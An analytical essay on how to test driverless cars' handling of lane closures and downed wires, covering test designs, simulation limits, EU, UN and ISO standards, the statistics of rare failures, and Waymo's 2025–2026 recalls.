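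The Clay Street cars did not respond when they were dragging something. A wire that releases at once cannot test whether a car detects this, so a separate test is needed at walking pace, with a cord that pulls back gently on the roof equipment for several metres. The car passes if it stops before the cord reaches its full length.

### What to measure

Five measurements cover both scenarios. The pass marks below are proposals, based on the stopping distances given earlier.

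| Measurement | Lane closure, 65 mph | Fallen wire, 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition distance | At least 150 m before the taper | At least 25 m before the tape, or 35 m before an untaped wire |
| Entry | No part of the car crosses the line of cones | No part of the car crosses the tape or touches the wire |
| Speed inside | Recorded after any entry | Recorded after any entry |
| Stopping place, if the car stops | Before the first cone | Before the tape, or at least 10 m from an untaped wire |
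| Needless stops on open-road controls | None, and no braking above 3 m/s² | None |

**Recognition distance** is the distance at which the car begins a sustained response, such as slowing down or moving over. At 65 mph, a five-second lane change covers 145 m. Under the European Commission's rules, a car bringing itself to a minimal risk condition should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and stopping at that rate from 65 mph takes about 120 m. The 150 m mark leaves room for either response. In the second run, the car is already in the open lane and doesn't need to respond, so only entry is scored.

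Developers could also record how far the car is from the closure when the software first labels the lane as closed. The difference between that distance and the distance at which the car responds shows how much of the delay comes from the planner. An outside tester should still score the car's behaviour, because a correct label doesn't protect a road crew if the car still drives in.

The test has to draw the construction zone's boundary through the places where cones are missing. Otherwise a car that drove through a gap left by three missing cones would not count as having entered, and it would pass despite making the mistake the test is meant to find.

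A car that enters the off-limits area fails the test at any speed, but its speed inside helps rank failures by severity. A car that crosses the boundary at 20 mph and stops within 10 m has a much less dangerous fault than one that continues at 65 mph.

**Matched controls** are open roads that resemble the closures as closely as possible. Without them, a car that stopped for every cone would get a perfect score. For the lane closure, the crew moves the same cones onto the shoulder and leaves the lights, markings and traffic unchanged. For the wire, the crew raises the cable to 5.5 m, the normal height of a trolleybus wire, and ties the tape to a single pole so that it flutters beside the road.

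Many cars would probably miss the 35 m mark for an untaped wire, because a 10 mm wire covers only about half a pixel at that distance with the camera assumed earlier. The test is easier at 15 mph, because the car can stop about 8 m after it recognises the wire and needs only 18 m in total. At 18 m, the wire covers a full pixel. If a company's cars fail at 30 mph but pass at 15 mph, the company has grounds for a lower speed limit after a storm. If they fail at both speeds, it should keep them off the street until crews have checked it.

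### Closed courses and public roads

On a closed course, the tester controls where every cone goes and can repeat a failure. Foam vehicles and dummies replace lorries and workers, so nobody is at risk if the car drives in. A course for the lane closure needs well over a kilometre of straight road, because the taper alone is 238 m long and the car has to approach at full speed. Many small test sites built to look like city streets are too short for this.

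The developer should also map the course before the crew puts out the cones, so that the map shows the lane as open, as it would on a road the car knows. Remote assistance needs its own tests too. The European Commission's rules require scenarios in which remote support fails, including ones where the remote operator is absent. Testers can run the closure tests first with remote assistance off, then with it on and a realistic delay.

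Public roads add wear, dirt and odd layouts that no test crew would think of. A company can find these conditions by sending cars with safety drivers to closures that road agencies have announced for that night. The car should not receive the closure record, so that the tests show what it recognises on its own.

A safety driver will take over before the car enters a closed area, which can hide the fault that the test is meant to find. The driver should therefore intervene at a preset distance from the cones, and the developer should save the path that the software was planning at that moment. If that path crosses the cones, the run counts as an entry.

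### How far to trust a simulation

The simplest simulators skip the sensors and give the planner a finished list of objects. They can show whether the planner avoids a lane listed as closed, and they use so little computing power that testers can run thousands of variations. But they cannot reveal a failure to recognise the closure, because the closure is already in the list. Finding that kind of failure requires simulated camera images and lidar points for the perception software to interpret.

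In February 2026, Waymo introduced a generator of this kind, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive scenes, and produces camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather, partly through written instructions, and Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulated scene, so a news video of a badly marked closure could become a test within days.

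A simulated scene can look realistic and still be a poor test. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues compared simulation with reality, using an automated car and a pedestrian dummy on a Californian test track. They found that 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and about 93% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests, but it missed some unsafe cases. The researchers ran a few dozen track tests at most, and a person-sized dummy is much easier to simulate than a wire.

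Thin objects are probably the hardest case for generated images. Video generators commonly compress an image into a coarser grid before processing it. If each cell of the grid stands for 8 × 8 pixels, a wire one pixel wide fills an eighth of a cell. The generator may drop the wire, thicken it or shift it slightly between frames, which could make it easier or harder to detect than a real one. A lidar generator that produces only one distance per pulse would leave out the weak first echo that wire detection depends on. Waymo has not published a comparison of its generated wires, tape or cones with real ones.

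A developer can measure the gap by running the same layouts in both places. Overall agreement is a misleading score for this, as an invented set of 100 paired runs shows:

| | Stayed out on the track | Entered on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed out in simulation | 86 | 8 |
| Entered in simulation | 4 | 2 |

The simulator caught only two of the ten track runs in which the car entered the closure, even though simulator and track results agree in 88% of runs. The developer should therefore report the share of real failures that the simulator catches, separately for cones, tape and wires. For wires, the developer should also compare the number of lidar points on the cable and the distance at which the software first detects it in the simulator and on the track.

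The European Commission's rules require manufacturers to show that simulated results correlate with physical tests for the scenario concerned. Simulation cannot be the sole basis for approval or replace the required physical tests. This seems right, especially for wires, because there is little evidence on thin objects.

### What the standards ask for

Three technical standards shape most developers' safety work. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera and working software fail to recognise a taped-off street. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, then try to reduce the dangerous situations, both known and unknown. ISO 34502 gives a method for building test scenarios and sorts disturbances by whether they affect perception, traffic or vehicle control. UL 4600 calls for a safety case and lists many things the developer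 should consider in it. None of the three prescribes a test with a pass mark for street closures or downed wires, so a company could follow them all and still choose easy layouts for its tests.

The European Commission's rules are more specific, listing road works among the things a driverless vehicle must detect and respond to. They also require a test, on a public road, of temporary changes such as road maintenance marked by "traffic signs, cones and other signalisation". The car must do this test without a lead vehicle, then behind a car, then behind a motorcycle. The authority chooses the combinations of parameters, but the rules don't specify cone spacing, lighting or how many cones are missing.

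A company can avoid this test by leaving construction zones out of its ODD, because the rules don't require listed scenarios outside the ODD to be tested. The car must still detect the edge of its ODD, and the authority has to check some scenarios that test this. The authority could therefore test whether the car stays out of a construction zone it isn't designed to enter, although the rules don't explicitly mention such a test.

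Another test in the EU rules covers blocked lanes. The suggested objects include a dustbin and a fallen traffic sign, but not wires. A further test checks that the car does not brake hard for a "passable object", one it can roll over without unreasonable risk, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Caution tape fits that definition if the tester considers only the tape itself, which is another reason to test it as a signal instead of an obstacle.

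*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 without changing the roadworks test. It added tests for automated parking that use a "smallest relevant object". The manufacturer must specify this object, and the tester places it at set points, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The object represents a small person, but the idea would work for wires. A taxi company could declare the thinnest wire its cars detect from 35 m, and an authority could check the claim with a mock wire.

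The United Nations rules are newer. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. It voted twice because vehicle standards fall under two agreements with different members. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members of the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals, but that the 1998 agreement, under which the United States, Canada and China voted, has no such provision.

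The version for the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. Adoption does not by itself bind Waymo in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start adding some or all of the rules to its own law, and can give notice if it decides it cannot.

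The UN rules leave more to the manufacturer's own evidence than the EU's do. According to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must validate their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that, under the January draft, authorities judge whether the test environments are suitable and may require demonstrations or further tests.

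NHTSA's summary of the draft lists six groups of requirements, none specific to closures or wires. The closest provision is in UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation*, under which a driverless car should detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents. The guidance gives "avoid specific road" as an example and allows the instruction to be a written sign. A police officer's closure sign would seem to qualify, but a contractor's row of cones may not, unless authorities read "road-safety agent" broadly. The guidance was still a proposal when drafters prepared it for their September session, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

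This flexibility is useful because a fixed test becomes outdated and encourages developers to design for it. However, it also means that two authorities can accept very different evidence about the same closure. According to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, China has drafted a more detailed mandatory national standard with standardised test scenarios, which was going through approval in June 2026. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

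| Document | Required closure test | Required wire test | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, ISO 34502, UL 4600 | No | No | Published technical standards |
| EU rules of 2022 | Yes, if roadworks are in the ODD | None listed | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN rules, 1958 agreement | None in the published summaries | None in the published summaries | In force from January 2027 if too few members object |
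| UN rules, 1998 agreement | None in the published summaries | None in the published summaries | Adopted, with national law to follow |

### What developers publish about their own tests

Waymo has published more about its methods than most of its competitors. It combines simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving, and its general criteria for releasing software include collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and blocked progress. These publications do not give a pass mark for closures or the results of closure tests.

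Waymo's best-known test results concern collisions. In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo simulated reconstructed fatal crashes, with the company's software driving the vehicle that had to react to another road user's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the collisions, compared with 62.5% for a model of a human driver who is never distracted or impaired. These results are useful evidence about emergency reactions, but a car could do very well in such a test and still drive into an empty closed lane.

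Waymo could publish closure test results without disclosing its software. A table with the number of layouts, entries, recognition distances and needless stops would let outsiders compare one release with the next. The company presumably had similar figures when it decided to return to freeways after the June recall.

### Driving datasets for rare situations

Testing on public datasets is cheaper, and anyone can do it. WOD-E2E, the set of rare scenes from Waymo's logs, has 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each. It includes images from eight cameras, the car's past motion and a route instruction, but no lidar. Construction has its own category, so researchers can compare planners' performance in construction zones and elsewhere.

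However, the recordings do not change in response to the planner. If it steers slightly towards the closed lane, the next image still shows the view from the car that made the recording, so small errors never build up into an incursion. A high score therefore shows that the planner chose a good path from a good position, but it must also keep the car out of a closed lane after the car has drifted towards it.

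In an interactive simulator such as the open-source CARLA, the car's actions change what it encounters next. One of CARLA's standard scenarios places a small construction site in the car's lane, and the car has to go around it. Because the site is a physical obstacle, a planner can pass this scenario by avoiding solid objects, even if it treats an empty lane behind cones as open.

A better public test would start with real recordings of approaches to closures and reconstruct the surroundings so that the planner could change course. It would include long, empty closed lanes as well as matched open roads, which collections of difficult scenes naturally leave out. ROADWork could supply some of the closure scenes.

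### Why the layouts have to stay secret

A developer that knows the exact test layouts can train on them, even without meaning to cheat. Engineers naturally fix the failures in front of them, and after a few rounds the software may handle those 16 closures well and others badly. Suppose that it has learned all 16 published layouts but would enter 20% of new ones. It will pass the published test every time. With 16 fresh layouts, it will enter about three on average, and its chance of passing them all is

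0.8¹⁶ ≈ 2.8%

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by using software that detected when a diesel car was being tested in a laboratory and cut pollution only during the test. A driverless car could similarly learn to recognise a test track through training, without anyone intending it, for example because the foam lorry there always looks the same.

The tester should publish the factors, their ranges and the pass marks, so that developers know what counts as good performance. It should draw the specific combinations only after the developer has frozen the software, and keep them secret. Using different roads, cone types and mock vehicles also helps, because rearranging familiar objects may not make a test new enough.

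The EU's rules are a partial solution. They let the authority choose the test parameters and require it to record them in a report so that others can repeat the tests. Once a manufacturer has seen the test layouts, they are useful for checking that an old fault has not returned, but the next release needs new ones. An authority that can't afford a new set for every software update could at least require one after each recall.

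## How much evidence is enough, before launch and after a fix

A closed-course test can show that a car enters a particular closure, but not how often a fleet will do so on real roads. To estimate that rate, a developer needs to know how many closures its cars have encountered and how many they entered.

### Why total miles say little

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) on how many miles automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous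 miles.

The distance needed depends on how common the event is. Injuries were about 77 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which is more than enough to judge injuries and not far short of RAND's figure for deaths.

Miles are a much poorer measure for closures, because two fleets can drive the same distance and meet very different numbers of them. When a member of a safety engineers' mailing list read RAND's graph as requiring a million miles to match the human crash rate, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the comparison holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers face. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane every 200 miles at night and every 2,000 miles by day. A 600,000-mile freeway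 test would then include 3,000 closures at night but only 300 by day.

The two parts of the problem are easier to see in a formula:

incursions per mile = closures met per mile × share of those closures entered

An operator can reduce the first factor by changing where and when its cars drive. Waymo did this on 6 November 2026, when it cut its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. That protects workers, but a later fall in incursions per mile would not show that the software had improved. The right measure of the software is incursions per closure the cars meet.

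High mileage can still suggest that a known fault has happened more than once. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, it had a report of only one incident. But Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week, so the agency judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents "high". The Austin school district soon documented 19 incidents.

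A count of the closures that cars encounter has to include the ones the software missed, because the cars are most likely to enter those. To find them, a company can compare its cars' routes with road agencies' closure records, then have people check video from a sample of the trips.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a car enters a closure with probability p each time it meets one, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without an entry is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

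(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the solution is close to

p = 3/n

If a fleet has met 3,000 closures and entered none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its rate of entry. If the true rate were higher than that, a record with no entries would occur less than 5% of the time. With one entry, the fleet needs about 4,700 encounters to support the same claim, and with two it needs about 6,300.

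A company can defeat this test by fixing the software after each failure, resetting the count and reporting only the run that succeeded. Suppose it tries ten versions, each with a true entry rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without an entry, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company should therefore report every attempt.

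Small track tests give only a weak bound on how often a car will enter a closure. If a car stays out of all 16 layouts in the closed-course test, the upper bound is about 17%, and even that assumes the layouts are a random sample of real closures. Testers choose hard layouts, so the track is better for finding faults than for estimating how often they will occur.

Whether entering 1 in 1,000 closures is good enough depends on the size of the fleet. If the cars encounter 100 closures a night, they will enter one every ten nights on average, or about 36 a year. Waymo's two freeway filings list 24 incursions for 2026, and the DMV considered the problem serious enough to bar the cars.

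Proving from ordinary driving that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 100,000 closures would take 300,000 encounters without an entry. A developer might try to save time by concentrating on difficult closures. If 1% of closures have missing cones or misleading paint, and the cars never enter the other 99%, then a rate below 1 in 1,000 on the difficult ones puts the overall rate below 1 in 100,000. But confirming from road data alone that the cars never enter easy closures would still take hundreds of thousands of encounters, so the developer would need to support that assumption with simulation and a good understanding of why past failures happened.

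### Ten cars at one closure

The rule of three assumes that each encounter provides fresh evidence. Ten cars with the same software that reach the same cones on the same night provide much less than ten independent encounters. Survey statisticians use a correction for this kind of clustering:

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)·r)

Here n_eff is the equivalent number of independent encounters, m is the number of cars that meet each closure, and r is the correlation between their results. When r is 0, one car's result doesn't help predict the next car's, and when r is 1, all the cars that meet a closure get the same result.

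With ten cars per closure and a correlation of r = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so 3,000 encounters provide about as much evidence as 366 independent ones. The table shows how this number changes with r.

| Correlation r | Value of 3,000 encounters | Upper bound if no car enters | Clean encounters needed to show under 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,071 | 0.28% | 8,400 |
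| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 16,500 |
| 0.8 | 366 | 0.82% | 24,600 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.00% | 30,000 |

Sending more cars to the same closure adds little evidence. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, any number of cars at one closure counts as at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 independent encounters. Testing provides far more evidence when the cars are spread out, ideally with one car at each of 3,000 closures.

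The correction is only a rough guide for events this rare. A clean record gives no information about r, so the developer has to estimate it from earlier failures. The clusters among the 2026 freeway incursions suggest a high correlation, but a proper estimate would also require the number of cars that met the same closures and stayed out. Repeated trips through roadworks that last three weeks are also correlated, since a car that handles them on Monday will probably handle them on Tuesday.

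### What a fix has to show

A software update can change how a car behaves at any closure, so the old version's record at closures is weak evidence about the new one. Developers usually begin with **regression tests**, rerunning earlier situations to check that the update fixed the fault and broke nothing else.

After the spring incursions, Waymo could have tested the June software by replaying the 13 approaches from its logs. It would also have needed to test the software on closures its engineers had never seen, for the same reason that track layouts should stay secret. Waymo has not published results from either kind of test.

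The next step is a staged return to service. In the first stage, cars with a specialist behind the wheel might drive to 300 different closures. If the cars enter 1 in 100 closures, this stage has a 95% chance of finding the fault. If they enter 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 26%. A second stage, with a few driverless cars, would need many more closures and should end if a car enters one. The company should set the length of each stage by the number of closures the cars encounter, because several weeks without an entry may include very few closures.

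Waymo's return to freeways shows that a quiet period can be misleading. Public rides resumed on 29 July, and the November filing lists no incursions before 1 October, about nine weeks later, then eleven in 40 days. At the autumn rate, about 18 incursions would be expected in those nine weeks. Even if the eleven came from only four separate closures, the chance of nine weeks without an incursion would be about 1 in 600.

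Something other than luck therefore probably changed. The cars may have met more closures in the autumn because Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, as Engadget reported, and opened Austin's freeways in September. A later software release may have made the cars worse at handling closures. There may also have been earlier incursions that the filing does not list. Waymo could check the first two explanations by counting how many closures the cars encountered under each release.

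Encounter counts would also show how much the June fix helped. Without them, we know only that there were 13 incursions in spring and 11 in autumn. The fix could have helped a lot or not at all, depending on how many closures the cars encountered in each season.

| Closures met in autumn, compared with spring | Change in the share entered |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 69% higher |
| The same number | 15% lower |
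| Twice as many | 58% lower |
| Five times as many | 83% lower |

Even if the number of closures was the same, counts this small are consistent with anything from a 62% fall to an 89% rise, and clustering widens that range.

The June fix was meant to improve recognition, but Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo's cars were still "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes in the autumn.

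### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus defect is a useful comparison because outsiders could count some of the failures and because it began with a software update. According to NHTSA's recall file, the update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' actions, which led the cars to set off again too early.

An engineer working on prediction would have had no particular reason to think about school buses. A standard set of school-bus tests, run on every release, might have caught the problem before Waymo deployed the software widely in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events, and Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

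In December, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The company's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall filing does not include the figures.

The Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. Later cases are harder to explain this way. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* cites a district spokesperson about a 20th citation, issued after Waymo said it had fixed the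 problem. By late January the total was 23, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had opened its own inquiry, according to Education Week (2026).

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a remedy had worked. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

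That is good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the query came nearly a year after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 24 in the next twelve. Most would have happened after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80%. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per bus encountered would have fallen further. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes. The recall dealt with cars that stopped and then set off too soon, but a car that never recognised the bus would need a different remedy.

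Waymo's answer to the query has a similar weakness. The company told Reuters that its cars had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). But school buses drive much less in the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and pass it to the police. Waymo could make a stronger case by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars met each month and how many they passed.

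Even so, the public knows more about this fault than about the freeway incursions. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars even if their software didn't detect the bus. Rows of cones don't have such cameras, so outsiders usually learn of an incursion only if the police, a passenger or a worker reports it.

### What regulators find out

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. As amended in 2025, it defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The order therefore does not require a company to report that its car drove through a closed lane without hitting anything.

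On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. By contrast, the school-bus investigation, which involved no collisions, began with a media report, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). An Atlanta television station had broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round a bus.

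Recall law can reveal such cases, but usually later. A manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA after determining that a safety defect exists. Unless the agency steps in, the company decides this itself, and it can take a while to conclude that several odd events amount to a defect. Waymo decided on the June recall 58 days after the first incursion in Phoenix, and on the school-bus recall 71 days after the first known event.

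Regulators sometimes learn about a problem before the public does. Waymo said in June that it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators" about the freeway problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. It is unclear how much detail Waymo gave them.

Most of the autumn incursions apparently became public only through the second recall. Before that, the DMV had described three cars at Burlingame and one that tried to pass the police on Interstate 280. Seven of Waymo's eleven incursions were new to the public if the eleven included all four of these cars, eight if Waymo left out the car on Interstate 280, and nine if it included that car but counted Burlingame as one incident.

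The California DMV's 2026 rules close part of this gap. Police can now cite a company for traffic violations by its driverless cars, which can create a record even when nobody is hurt. But an officer still has to learn of the violation, and many freeway closures have no police present. The DMV's 2025 drafts also proposed regular reports on hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles, but a car that drives smoothly through an empty closed lane would produce none of those.

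A fairly short report could answer the main question. For each software release, the company would list how many different closures its cars encountered, how many cars encountered each one, how many entered and how fast they went inside. A regulator could check the number of closures against road agencies' records without needing access to the company's software.

The DMV's conditions for lifting the freeway ban, as CBS News reported them, do not include a number of closures or a maximum entry rate. If the department set the maximum at 1 in 1,000 and a test fleet could reach 60 different closures a night, 50 nights without an entry would be enough. Waymo could collect this evidence in its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, without exposing workers to driverless cars.

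### Waymo's safety record and the risk to road workers

Waymo responded to the order by pointing out that the recent incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also says its technology makes roads safer overall, and there is good evidence for that. In December 2025 the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in its cities, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries. By June 2026 it put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 92%. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the broader claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

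In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. However, their data ended in January 2025, ten months before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public, so the study provides almost no evidence about freeway closures.

The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road. Miles are a sensible denominator for ordinary crashes because such crashes can happen almost anywhere people drive.

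An overall crash rate can hide a rare but serious fault. Suppose the taxis caused four serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have caused 50, a reduction of 92%. If a taxi then entered a closure and killed a worker, the reduction would only fall to 90%. Waymo could still truthfully say that its cars were much safer than human drivers, even though the DMV would have good reason to keep them away from road crews.

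No one was injured in the 24 incursions but, by the same calculation as before, that record is consistent with injuries in as many as 12% of incursions. If the 24 came from only ten separate closures, and cars at the same closure would all have had the same outcome, the figure rises to about 26%. The true risk may be far lower, but 24 cases are too few to establish that.

According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV was concerned about the danger to road workers, who had not chosen to ride. A passenger may benefit from taking a Waymo instead of driving, but a worker behind the cones gets little of that benefit and bears much of the added risk.

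Waymo's overall record would be a strong argument against taking its cars off every road, because many passengers would then ride with human drivers and probably have more crashes. It is a much weaker argument against this order, which doesn't affect service on surface streets. The order could still do some harm if passengers switch to human-driven cars for longer trips.

### How often human drivers enter closures

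Human drivers enter construction zones too. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade group, 60% of highway contractors reported at least one crash into their work zones in the previous year. That figure can't be compared directly with Waymo's, because it counts contractors instead of closures and leaves out drivers who entered a work zone without hitting anything.

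A rough calculation still suggests that human drivers do much better than 1 in 1,000. Suppose 8,000 vehicles pass a freeway closure during an eight-hour night. At 1 in 1,000, eight would enter it every night, and crews could hardly work. If only one vehicle a month entered, the rate would be 1 in 240,000. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need about 720,000 independent encounters without an entry to show that it was at least as good.

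No company could collect that many before launch, so a claim that its cars match human drivers at closures would have to rest partly on difficult track tests and simulation. Better data on human drivers would at least make the target clearer. A camera on a crew's vehicle could count how many driverless and human-driven cars pass the closure and how many enter it. This count would also meet Thomas's condition, because both groups would face the same cones on the same night.
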